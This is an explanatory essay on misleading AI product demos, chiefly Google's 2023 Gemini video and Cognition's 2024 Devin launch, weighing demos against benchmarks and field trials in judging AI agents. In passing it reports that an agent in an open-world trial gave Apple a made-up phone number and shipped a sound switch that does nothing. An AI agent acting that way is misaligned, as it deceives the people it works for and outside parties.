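# Misleading AI product demos and the underrating of AI agents, 2023 to 2026

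## AI agents, product demos and measured results

AI companies often introduce a new system with a short video, and some of these videos have made the system look better than it was. In December 2023 Google released an edited video of its Gemini model. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, an AI system for programming, with a video that overstated what Devin had done. Both videos drew a backlash. During 2025 systems like Devin, which the industry calls AI agents, improved quickly on published tests, while many commentators continued to call them hype.

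Misleading demos may have taught people to underrate agents, but the order of events does not establish that they did. People had other reasons to doubt agents, and some of their doubts were correct at the time. Sorting this out requires defining a few terms and comparing what a demo can show with what a test can show.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in a message and returns a reply. If a programmer pastes in a bug report, the chatbot suggests some code, and the programmer then has to put it in the right file, run the program and find out whether it works. An AI agent carries out those steps as well. It is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. People used to mean very different things by "agent". Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes collecting 211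 definitions on Twitter before settling on much the same idea, a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A coding agent reads, edits, runs and tests code in a software project. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a web browser.

The model itself produces only text, so it relies on surrounding software, called the scaffold (or harness), to run tools. The scaffold also gives the model memory and a loop in which to act. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the text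 so far, and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats, potentially hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes how the loop let Devin correct its own mistake while fixing a bug in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Devin started with the bug report and a copy of the code. The bug report included a suggested line, which Devin added exactly as written, but the line used a variable that did not exist yet. A chatbot with the same first answer would have left the programmer with a broken program. Devin went on to put the bug report's sample test into the project's test file, ran the tests and got errors. With the errors now in its input, it corrected the code, ran the tests again, and stopped when they passed.

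When an agent changes files or a database, its closing message is only a report of the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. An evaluator has to check the airline's database to see whether the reservation exists. Someone watching a demo video usually sees only the message.

A score also depends on both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench test, then 95 percent after researchers corrected faults in the grading and the tasks and used a less restrictive scaffold. Because these changes were combined, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the scaffold, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports more generally that changing the scaffold can change an evaluation's conclusion.

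### What a demo can hide

In a demo, a company shows one run it picked, and the audience rarely learns how many other runs there were. The phrase "fake demo" covers at least four practices, some worse than others.

An *edited demo* is a recording of real model output that somebody cut, sped up or re-voiced so that it looks better than the actual session. For example, a company can cut out the waiting. Agents are slow, and 72 percent of Devin's successful runs in Cognition's test took more than ten minutes. Some cutting is therefore reasonable if the company discloses it in a caption. Without the caption, viewers get a false idea of the agent's speed and cannot tell whether a person stepped in during the missing minutes.

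*Cherry-picking* means showing successes without saying how many attempts failed, which hides how reliable an agent is. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which evaluators call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, pass@k is 89 percent and pass^k is about one in ten million. So a company whose agent fails four times out of five will very probably have a flawless recording after ten attempts, and viewers can't tell from that recording whether the agent ever fails.

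*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The study tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, running each one five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Consistency on a task was scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or none gives 1, while three out of five gives 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models.

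Changing the prompt or the inputs hides how much help the system had. In *How it's Made*, the post that accompanied Google's Gemini video, Chen (2023) gives the model still photographs of a hand and a typed hint that they belong to a game. This kind of help can improve results a lot. Devin resolved 13.86 percent of the issues in Cognition's main test, but when Cognition also supplied the tests that the new code would have to pass, Devin resolved 23 percent of a sample of 100. Cognition disclosed the change and warned against comparing the higher figure with other results. A video of a successful run could look much the same with or without the tests. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were still sensitive to paraphrases that kept an instruction's meaning, so even an innocent rewording can affect the result.

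A demo can also mislead by misdescribing the task. Even when the run is unedited and typical, the agent may have done an easier or different job from the one in the caption. Critics made this complaint about Cognition's video of Devin on a freelance job. The problem is hard to catch because the footage itself can be accurate, so someone has to compare it with the original assignment. A *staged demo* is one whose task, inputs or conditions differ from what it leads the viewer to believe, so the term covers a hidden hint as well as a misdescribed job.

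A single run can still be useful. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for careful one-off trials on long, real tasks, because one success shows that something is feasible even if it is weak evidence about a typical attempt. They had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. A promotional video could have ended with the approval, but Kapoor and colleagues also reported two rehearsals, a cost of about $1,000 and five human interventions, one of them because the agent could not find login details it already had. They found in the logs that the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number, and the published app has a sound switch that does nothing.

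### Demos, benchmarks and field trials

Few companies document a demo that thoroughly. The usual alternatives limit how much a company can choose what the audience sees, but each has its own weakness.

| Evidence | What happens | What counts | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | A company shows a run of its choice | The run on screen, out of an unknown number | It gives no success rate |
| Benchmark | Agents attempt a fixed set of tasks | Every task, failures included | The grader can be wrong about the work |
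| Field trial | Users do their own tasks, with and without the tool | Every task that users submit | Users can hold back the tasks where the tool helps most |

In the same month as its launch video for Devin, Cognition published the agent's results on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real issues from open-source projects in which a fix counts if the project's unit tests pass. Devin resolved 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues, or about one in seven, a success rate that viewers could not have worked out from the launch video. Cognition also described two of the failures in detail. In one, Devin edited the wrong part of an algebra program. In the other, it made the right kind of change in several files but missed two others.

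A benchmark measures whether a grader accepts the work, and graders err in both directions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench issues. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model did not consistently solve and found that 59.4 percent had material faults in the tests or the problem description, often tests that would reject a correct fix. These faults lower scores. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the official fix or specific wording for certain problems, a sign that answers had leaked, which raises scores.

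METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing fixes that agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on their ability. Still, a score of 60 percent does not mean that an agent would produce usable fixes for 60 out of 100 tasks. Rankings of agents based on one benchmark are also unreliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* puts their projected reliability at about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 when the same number of tasks comes from nine benchmarks.

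Field trials come closest to showing what most users care about, which is whether a tool helps with their own work. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI coding tools, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers proposed the tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by an estimated 18 percent for ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4 percent for 47 new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero.

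By then the method had become less reliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR concluded that its estimates probably understate AI's benefit, and that the data are very weak evidence of its size.

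### Discounting and underrating

*Discounting* means giving a claim less weight because earlier claims of the same kind proved misleading. It is often sensible. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that demos leave him "extremely unimpressed", especially when someone has prepared them for show and he cannot try the product himself. Around 2014 he took a perfect ride in a Waymo self-driving car and thought the product was very close, but it still took a long time. He said this was because each further "nine" of reliability, from 90 percent to 99 and from 99 to 99.9, takes about the same amount of work, and a demo shows only that a system has reached the first nine, 90 percent.

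However, Karpathy's discount comes from self-driving cars and has no obvious connection to the Gemini or Devin demos. Blaming those two demos would require evidence that people gave claims about agents less weight afterwards than before, and that the demos were the reason. For example, a writer might cite them when dismissing a later product.

*Underrating* means predicting or reporting less capability than a stated measure later showed for the same date. OpenAI put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 80.9 percent in February 2026. A commentator who had predicted in January 2025 that the best agent would score 50 percent by early 2026 would have underrated agents by about 30 points on that test. Someone who wrote only that agents were hype gave no measure or date to compare with a result. Because the dates must match, a sceptic who said in March 2024 that Devin would fail on most real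 software issues was right, regardless of what agents could do two years later.

The choice of measure also matters. The imaginary commentator might also have expected AI tools to speed up experienced programmers in early 2025, which was too optimistic according to METR's first trial. People who disagree about agents may also mean different things by the word. Karpathy said in the same interview that the "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day earlier. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) noted that Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern, while Willison meant a model that runs tools in a loop. A high score for fixing bugs therefore does not refute Karpathy's statement, which was about agents that can work like employees.

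A wary reader can discount an exaggerated claim about agents and reach an accurate estimate rather than one that is too low. Many people may also have underrated agents without ever seeing a misleading demo.

A viewer who learns that a video misled has good reason to trust that company's next video less. Whether the product works is a separate question, which customers can settle by trying it, and one company's marketing is poor evidence about whether language-model agents in general will work. In March 2024 a reader could have dismissed Cognition's video and still accepted the company's benchmark figure, because Cognition had published Devin's code changes and the grading software for others to check. When METR (2025) released its first field trial, which studied experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, it worried that readers would similarly overgeneralize and conclude that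 AI tools are not useful in general. METR's own research had recently shown AI systems completing tasks that take people one to two hours.

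## December 2023: Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a family of AI models that take in images, sound and video as well as text. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, and Google was trying to catch up. With the announcement, Google posted a YouTube video called "Hands-on with Gemini", which drew a million views in about a day, according to TechCrunch. In the video Gemini mostly comments on what a person puts on a table and hardly acts as an agent.

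### What the video seemed to show

The video shows a person's hands on the left of the screen and Gemini's answers on the right. A human voice asks questions, and a synthetic voice replies almost at once. Boing Boing (2023) described the scenes on launch day. The person draws a squiggle and adds to it until it looks like a bird on water, while the synthetic voice comments on the drawing and identifies it as a duck. When a blue rubber duck appears on the table, the voice says "What the quack?" The person squeezes the toy, it squeaks, and the voice predicts that it will float. Later scenes include a guessing game on a world map, a ball of paper hidden under one of three shuffled cups, and a round of rock-paper-scissors.

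In the video, Gemini appeared to follow a live camera, hear speech and other sounds, and reply without delay. It also seemed able to judge when to speak, because some of its remarks answered no question. Boing Boing's writer thought that Gemini would overtake ChatGPT if the released version was this good. Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conferences, wondered in a post whether the next Gemini could contribute to a board meeting within a year, and whether that would count as artificial general intelligence. The trade magazine Assembly quoted his post in its condensed version of Ars Technica's report.

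### How Google made it

When Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, asked Google about the video, a spokesperson said the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". So Google first filmed the hands, then sent Gemini frames from the footage with typed prompts and received written answers. The human voice in the soundtrack reads from the prompts, and the synthetic voice reads Gemini's answers. According to the report in Assembly, Google also picked the best exchanges for the video.

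Gemini never heard the toy duck squeak. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google showed the model a still image of the duck and asked what it was made of, then typed in that it squeaks when squeezed.

Using stills is less misleading than it sounds, since Gemini also processes real video as a sequence of frames, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023). But when people choose the frames, the model doesn't have to find three hand signs among hundreds of nearly identical pictures or answer before the scene changes. On 7 December, Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project, posted a second clip that shows the actual procedure. Gemini gets a set of instructions, then a still image with a typed question, and takes four to five seconds to write its answer, according to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that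 viral demo isn't completely real* (2023).

### Four scenes and their prompts

On launch day Google also published the developer post, in which Chen, a creative director at the company, goes through some of the prompting behind the video.

In the video's rock-paper-scissors scene, a hand silently makes a series of gestures and Gemini names the game unasked. In the post, when Gemini sees the gestures one at a time, it describes the open hand correctly but takes the fist for a person knocking on a wooden door and reads the two extended fingers as the number two. It names the game only after Chen shows it all three pictures together and adds "Hint: it's a game." From further pictures, it notices that the player is alternating between rock and scissors, and it advises more random play. Gemini could connect several pictures of hands and reason about the game, but the post contains no case where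 it recognised the game without the hint or from a moving hand.

The planets scene exaggerates less. The person lays down sticky notes with drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth and asks whether the order is correct. The typed prompt in Chen's post also includes instructions to consider the distance from the sun and explain the reasoning, which makes clear what kind of order is meant. Gemini still had to recognise the drawings and know where the planets belong, and it got both right. In Vinyals's clip it answers correctly without that hint, although TechCrunch noticed that the instructions in the clip described Gemini as an expert on planets and included a direction to consider the sequence of objects. Gemini's real ability was close to what the video implied, and viewers were mainly misled about how vague a question it could handle.

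The difference was much larger with the cups. In the video, the person shuffles three cups and Gemini finds the ball. Chen instead began by telling Gemini where the ball was and giving it a notation for the three positions, such as "empty, empty, ball". He then worked through two example swaps, each with still images of hands on the cups, the numbers of the two cups that changed places, and the ball's new position. Given images of a third swap, Gemini correctly wrote that cups 1 and 3 had changed places and updated the notation. Chen admitted that Gemini did not always succeed and that it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped, but he gave no failure rate. Gemini could tell from a photograph which cups someone was moving and keep a written record, whereas the video implied that it could follow one of three identical cups through continuous motion.

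Google gave Gemini the idea for the map game, at least in the only version that Google documented. In the video, the person asks Gemini to come up with a game based on what it sees, and it proposes "guess the country". In Chen's version, the instructions describe the whole game, including the rule that each clue must fit only one country, and give an example round about Greenland with a wrong guess and a right one. Gemini did then write a clue about kangaroos and koalas, and it could tell from photographs that a finger pointing at Brazil was a wrong guess and one pointing at Australia was right.

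That qualification matters because the post and the video don't fully match. A Google spokesperson said that the human voice reads "real excerpts from the actual prompts". This fits the planets scene, where the soundtrack only leaves out the hint, but it is harder to believe for a scene with two toy cars. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) compared the spoken question, which asks which car would go faster based on its design, with the prompt in Chen's post, which asks whether the left or the right car is more aerodynamic and requests specific visual details. The spoken question is not an excerpt from that prompt. Google may have run several versions of each scene, and the post, which promises only "some of the prompting approaches" from the video, doesn't include the duck scene.

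### What Google disclosed

Google disclosed some of this in three places. The law firm Kelley Drye and Pixel Envy's blog post *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* recorded the wording.

| Place | What it told the viewer | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text at the start of the video | Google tested Gemini by "showing it a series of images"; sequences were shortened | Typed questions, hints and worked examples |
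| YouTube description, below the "more" button | Google had reduced the delay and shortened the answers | That Gemini received neither live video nor speech |
| Developer post, linked from the description | Still images and prompts for several scenes | The duck scene and any failure rate |

Someone who only watched the video would have learned that Google had shortened it. The phrase about a series of images is accurate, but viewers could easily take it as a loose description of video, and nothing on the screen corrects the impression that Gemini is listening. To find out about the hints, a viewer had to expand the description, follow the link to a long post for developers and compare it with the footage.

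Even technology writers misunderstood the video. Pixel Envy's writer quotes the opening text and the description, but says he had still expected a real session that was only sped up, and he felt cheated. DailyAI's writer was so excited that he missed the opening text. These are only a few reactions, but if technology writers got the wrong idea, most casual viewers probably did too. Google cut and re-voiced the recording, so it was an edited demo. It was also a staged demo, because the inputs differed from those shown on screen, and this is the more serious fault.

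### The column, the defence and the inquiry

Olson's column, which Bloomberg published on 7 December, was the first to report that Gemini had worked from stills and typed text. She also complained that the video did not name the model, which was probably Gemini Ultra, a version that Google had not yet released. She pointed out that Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already old, by only a few percentage points on most benchmarks in Google's own table, and that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had shown that ChatGPT could do many of the things in the video. Yet even Olson, the video's best-known critic, gave Gemini too much credit when she picked out its ball-tracking as an ability that other AI models lacked. The cup scene, in which Gemini appeared to track the ball, was among those that needed the most help.

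Google defended the video as genuine. "All the user prompts and outputs in the video are real, shortened for brevity," Vinyals wrote in a post quoted by Science Surf's *The Goggle Gemini video a fake?*. He added that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. Four days later, Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google Assistant and the Bard chatbot, told a conference that the video was "completely real" (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She acknowledged only that Google had shortened parts of it.

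This defence answers an accusation that the main critics had not made. TechCrunch called the video fake but accepted that Gemini had apparently generated the responses. It objected that the video showed a different kind of interaction from the one Google had carried out. Vinyals's "could look like" describes a possible product and so nearly concedes that point, but Hsiao's "completely real" does not. TechCrunch also asked how anyone could now trust Google's claims about what its models do. Most of the distrust at that stage was aimed at Google, although DailyAI asked whether AI capabilities in general were hitting a ceiling.

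The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, later opened an inquiry as part of its routine monitoring into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responds to voice and video prompts, and how quickly. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) announced on 12 September 2024 that Google had agreed to hide the video from searches and show it only alongside the post that explains how Google made it. The Division did not review the claims on their merits, so it did not rule on whether the video was deceptive. For compliance purposes, it treats the claims as though it had recommended that Google drop them. According to Kelley Drye, the Division was not concerned that people who saw the video alongside the post would be misled.

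### How far ahead of reality was it?

Part of what the video implied was already possible with a competitor's model. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a project called "real-gemini" that a developer created late on 8 December, two days after Google's video. It combined GPT-4 Vision, OpenAI's model that accepts images, with separate programs for transcribing speech and generating a synthetic voice. The developer last changed the project about 40 minutes after creating it.

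A YouTuber called Greg Technology made a better-known remake. Android Authority's *YouTuber uses GPT-4 Vision to do Google's Gemini demo actually in real-time* (2023) reported on 12 December that his version answered spoken questions live and recognised hand signs, a drawing and the game he was playing. It was slower than the Gemini in Google's video, with a noticeable pause before each answer. He released the code, and Tom's Guide's *YouTuber recreates 'faked' Google Gemini video* described getting it running on a laptop within minutes. In that test, it identified gestures, a glass coffee cup, and a book, including its title and author.

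GPT-4 Vision could not take in video either. Another developer, Julien De Luca, wanted his own rebuild to run in real time, with streamed video and spoken questions and answers. According to Geeky Gadgets, he had to feed the model a series of images and screenshots instead. Google had done roughly the same by hand, but De Luca's software collected the pictures during the conversation. A single programmer could therefore build a rough version of the video's live conversation in December 2023. Accounts of Greg Technology's remake mention gestures, the hand game and the duck, but no successful cup shuffle.

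Google's released model was less impressive than the video. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), published in January, compared four models on video questions that could not be answered from a single frame, and scored them by average ranking. Gemini Pro, the smaller version then available, scored 66.67, behind VideoChat at 78.13 and ahead of GPT-4 at 52.08, which lost points because of its safety restrictions. The paper concluded that Gemini's video ability did not differ much from the other models'. These results do not show what Ultra, the larger version, could do.

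In February 2024, Google launched a model that could take recorded video as input, which Willison (2024) called its most exciting feature in *The killer app of Gemini Pro 1.5 is video*. Google was slightly more candid about its demos by then. Fortune (2024) reported that when journalists questioned Vinyals at the launch, he implied that Google might have picked the examples in its new videos over less successful attempts.

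Google demonstrated a live version, Project Astra, at its annual developer conference on 14 May 2024, and described the prototype as a step toward a "universal AI agent". The stage presentation was again a recording, but Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* states that the company filmed its demos in continuous takes and in real time. Visitors could also try Astra themselves. PhoneArena's reporter attended a live session with a camera pointed down at a table, much like the set-up in the Gemini video, and found Astra more impressive in person. OpenAI had shown very similar abilities live the day before with GPT-4o, as Gizmodo (2024) noted. Neither company released live camera use to the public straight away. Google promised it for "later this year", according to 9to5Google (2024).

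The public got access to AI with real-time voice and camera input in December 2024. Google opened a streaming preview of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December, a year and five days after the video, and OpenAI added live video to the ChatGPT app on 12 December. Willison (2024) introduced ChatGPT to his chickens by name, and it could identify each one later in the same conversation. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 can hold real-time conversations over video* describes Google's less finished release as a preview for developers that required some technical setup.

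In December 2023, TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* carried the line "Real-time voice conversations not yet possible". This was a fair description of Gemini, but the remakes showed within days that it wasn't true of the technology in general. Gizmodo (2023) predicted that users would not have real-time video and voice features "anytime soon", but they had them in about a year. The prediction gave no date, so it isn't a clear case of underrating, but readers who took it to mean several years would have been wrong.

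AI models took much longer to manage the cup trick in Google's video than the conversation. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, made videos of three identical cups that change places five times in about 12 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro, a far newer model than the one in Google's video, found the ball 34 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It scored 80 percent on an existing set of filmed cup games, but many of those clips had transparent or distinctive cups. On the clips in that set with three identical cups and at least one swap, it scored 31 percent.

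Liu and Lee also discuss an older test in which arrows on the screen mark each swap. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56 percent on that test and was near chance without the arrows. The photographs in Chen's post, which show hands on the two cups about to move, probably gave Gemini similar help in 2023.

By October 2026 a general-purpose model could do the cup trick. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94 percent of Liu and Lee's cup videos but only 68.2 percent of 107 real cup games. GPT-6.1 solved all of Liu and Lee's videos and 92.5 percent of the real games. It did almost as well when the researchers mirrored the real videos, so it had probably not just memorised the answers. Google's own models still lacked this ability more than two years after the Gemini video.

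Speaking up at the right moment, as Gemini seemed to do with the rubber duck, is still difficult for AI. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave live video systems instructions such as reporting when water boils, and scored both timely replies and unnecessary ones. JoyAI-VL, a system built for live interaction, spoke during 89.9 percent of the videos in which it should have stayed silent throughout. Claude Sonnet 5 did best among the models prompted once per second of video, scoring 44.6 overall against 53.6 for human volunteers. That score ignores computing time. The commercial models tested this way, which were not the strongest of 2026, finished at most 6 percent of their responses within a second, so they could not have kept up with a live camera at that rate.

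## March and April 2024: the launch of Devin and the Upwork video

On 12 March 2024, three months after Google's Gemini video, Cognition launched Devin, which could use a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Cognition was a start-up whose founding team had ten gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It announced $21 million of investment along with the product.

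The company backed its claims with a benchmark score and a set of videos, and other people soon checked both. The score largely held up, but the best-known video, in which Devin seems to do a job for a client on the freelancing website Upwork, misdescribed the job.

### The launch claims

Cognition's chief executive announced Devin in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). He described it as a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions", and gave seven examples. In one, Devin built a website that runs the Game of Life, a simple simulation, and put it online. In another, it fixed a logarithm bug in an algebra program. The last was the Upwork job. Wu wrote that Cognition had tried giving Devin "real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too". He also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86 percent of the issues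 in SWE-bench, compared with a previous best of 1.96 percent.

News outlets repeated the Upwork claim as fact. Slashdot, a technology news site, carried a VentureBeat report that Devin could handle projects on Upwork, as "the startup has demonstrated". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called Devin a "quantum leap over known past efforts" in *On Devin*. Some readers also confused the Upwork claim with Devin's SWE-bench result. A copy of Mowshowitz's post, *Breakthrough in AI agents*, includes a summary by the model Claude 3 Opus, which credits Devin with completing real coding tasks on Upwork. A note in square brackets limits this to 13.8 percent of the tasks, but that figure comes from SWE-bench. Cognition never gave a success rate for freelance jobs, and SWE-Lancer, a public test built from such jobs, came out only in 2025.

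Gergely Orosz was sceptical within days, before anyone had analysed the video in detail. In *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, he pointed out that by Cognition's own figures Devin solved about one issue in seven, while a senior engineer would solve nearly all seven. He found the result impressive but thought Devin was still a prototype. He also suggested a commercial reason for Cognition's bold language. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, already had 1.3 million paying users, so a start-up offering just another assistant would struggle to get attention.

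### How SWE-bench scores an edit

The test that Wu cited was about five months old. *SWE-bench* (2023) took issues, which are bug reports or requests for new features, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It paired each issue with the pull request that resolved it, which is the set of changes that a programmer submitted to the project. Each pull request included at least one new test that failed on the old code and passed on the new.

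The researchers split each pull request into the changes to the program and the changes to the tests. An AI system sees neither. It gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from when the issue was open, and must produce its own edit. The grader applies this edit, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The issue counts as resolved only if all the tests pass. These are the same tests that validated the human programmer's solution, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

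The benchmark gives no partial credit, so Devin scored nothing for the scikit-learn change in which it missed two files. The tests can also be unfair. For one issue from the web framework Django, the hidden test expects an error message whose exact wording nobody could work out from the issue. Devin passed it only in the separate experiment in which Cognition supplied the tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the tests often cover too little, so an edit can pass without fixing the problem.

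Most of the issues are also small. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 196 of the 500 issues in the human-checked subset take under 15 minutes to fix, and only 45 take more than an hour. A freelance job usually involves more than fixing a small issue, including finding out what the client wants, which SWE-bench leaves out.

### Devin's 13.86 percent

Cognition published its method three days after the launch. To save time, it ran Devin on only a quarter of the test. For each issue, Devin got a standard prompt and a copy of the project, with the required Python software already installed. Nobody helped Devin during the run, and Cognition stopped it after 45 minutes if it had not finished.

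Cognition also tried to stop Devin from finding the answers. A copy of a project downloaded in 2024 would normally include the history of all later changes, including the real fix. Cognition deleted all history after the starting point and removed the link Devin could have used to download it again. Devin could still have looked up the fix on the web. Cognition says it read the successful runs by hand and found no case of this, but outsiders could not confirm this. The models inside Devin had also seen code from these projects in training, as had the models Cognition compared it with.

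The 79 successes came from a random sample of 570 issues, so the rate on the whole test could have been somewhat higher or lower. With a success rate p = 0.1386 and n = 570, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 17 percent. Even 11 percent would have been more than twice the best earlier result.

That earlier result came from Claude 2, which Anthropic had released in 2023. Claude 2 resolved 1.96 percent of issues when a search program chose which files to show it (the "unassisted" setting) and 4.80 percent when the testers gave it the files that needed changing (the "assisted" setting). Wu's announcement emphasised the lower figure, although he mentioned both. The chart in the technical report used the higher one.

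Neither setting is strictly comparable to Devin's, as Cognition acknowledged. Devin had to find the right files itself, which made its task harder than the assisted setting. But Claude 2 had to write its edit without running any code, while Devin could run the program, read the errors and try again for up to 45 minutes. Outsiders also didn't know which language model Devin used. The increase from 4.80 to 13.86 percent therefore combines the effects of a different model, a scaffold and much more computing time, and Cognition's figures give no way to separate them.

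### The re-check and the open-source rivals

Cognition had put Devin's edits online, so others could run the tests. OpenDevin, a project to build a similar open-source agent, did this to check its own grading software. It also ran the official fixes, which human programmers had written, through the same software.

| Issues | Number | Official fixes that passed | Devin's edits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
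| Counted by Cognition as resolved | 79 | 79 | 76 |
| Counted by Cognition as failed | 491 | 371 | 7 |
| All issues whose official fix passed | 450 | 450 | 83 |

OpenDevin confirmed 76 of the 79 successes. In the other three, Devin had changed the project's test files as well as the program, and the test changes conflicted with the hidden tests. One of the three was the scikit-learn bug, where Devin had added the bug report's sample test to the project. Cognition reset such files before grading, whereas OpenDevin applied Devin's published edits unchanged, so the conflicts are not evidence that Devin's repairs were wrong.

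The second row of the table is more surprising. In OpenDevin's check, seven edits that Cognition had counted as failures passed, while the official fixes failed for 120 of Devin's 570 issues, or about a fifth. OpenDevin blamed noise in the benchmark, though trouble with running old software on a new machine could have the same effect. Excluding those 120 issues raises Devin's score to 83 out of 450, or 18.4 percent. This figure is not comparable with other systems' scores on the full test, which would probably also rise if the same issues were excluded.

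OpenDevin could re-grade the edits but could not check how Devin had produced them. Only selected people from a waiting list had access to Devin, so no outsider could repeat the runs. The best indirect support for Devin's result came from Princeton University, whose researchers had helped to create SWE-bench. According to noze's *SWE-agent*, they released an open-source agent called SWE-agent on 2 April, three weeks after Devin's launch. Princeton University reported that the agent resolved 12.29 percent of the full test. SourceForge's *SWE-agent* gives a later figure of 12.47 percent.

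The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition* described SWE-agent's score of 12.29 percent as nearly matching Devin's. The two scores were statistically indistinguishable, because 12.29 percent is well within Devin's range of 11 to 17 percent. The Princeton team could also call its result the best on the full test, since Cognition had run only a quarter of it.

SWE-agent also helps explain where such scores came from. It used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that any developer could pay to use. The team built the scaffold, which gave the model simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and checked each edit for syntax errors. *SWE-agent* compared it on 300 issues with an agent that had only an ordinary Linux command line, and found that SWE-agent resolved 10.7 percentage points more. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus instead, it still resolved 10.5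 percent of the test.

Another research system did about as well. *MAGIS* (2024) describes a scaffold in which several language-model agents divide up the work on an issue. On 140 issues that both systems had attempted, the scaffold resolved 21 and Devin resolved 18. A difference of three issues is too small to show which was better, and the paper warns that the comparison may not be fair because Devin had more tools. Still, by spring 2024 several groups could reach a score in the low teens, and anyone who suspected Cognition of inventing its figure could download SWE-agent and get a similar one.

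### The job on Upwork

The Upwork client wanted to use existing AI models that detect road damage in photographs. The models and their code were in a public repository from 2020. The client asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", meaning on a computer rented from Amazon, and for an estimate of what the job would take. 80 Level's *“First AI Software Engineer” Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduces the post. Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence, which says what the client wanted to do with the models, and told it to figure out the rest. This left out the request for instructions, which came in the next sentence.

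In the footage, Devin makes a plan, writes and debugs code, runs a model on images and compiles a report with samples of the output, but it does not write the instructions.

In April, the software engineer Carl Brown went through the video frame by frame in "Debunking Devin", a video on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. Brown had 35 years of experience and used AI for his own programming. Most later criticism comes from his analysis, but some of its points are stronger than others.

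The most important criticism is that Devin did a different job from the one the client had posted. According to *Devin ai replacing web developers* (2024), an article by Gun.io, a firm that hires out human developers, Brown thought the client should have received instructions on which type of rented computer to choose, which operating system to use, how to install the software, how to deal with a four-year-old repository, and how to move the images onto the machine and the results off it. Brown added that a human freelancer would have begun by asking the client questions. He considered this kind of communication the hard part of software engineering, and thought AI could not do it.

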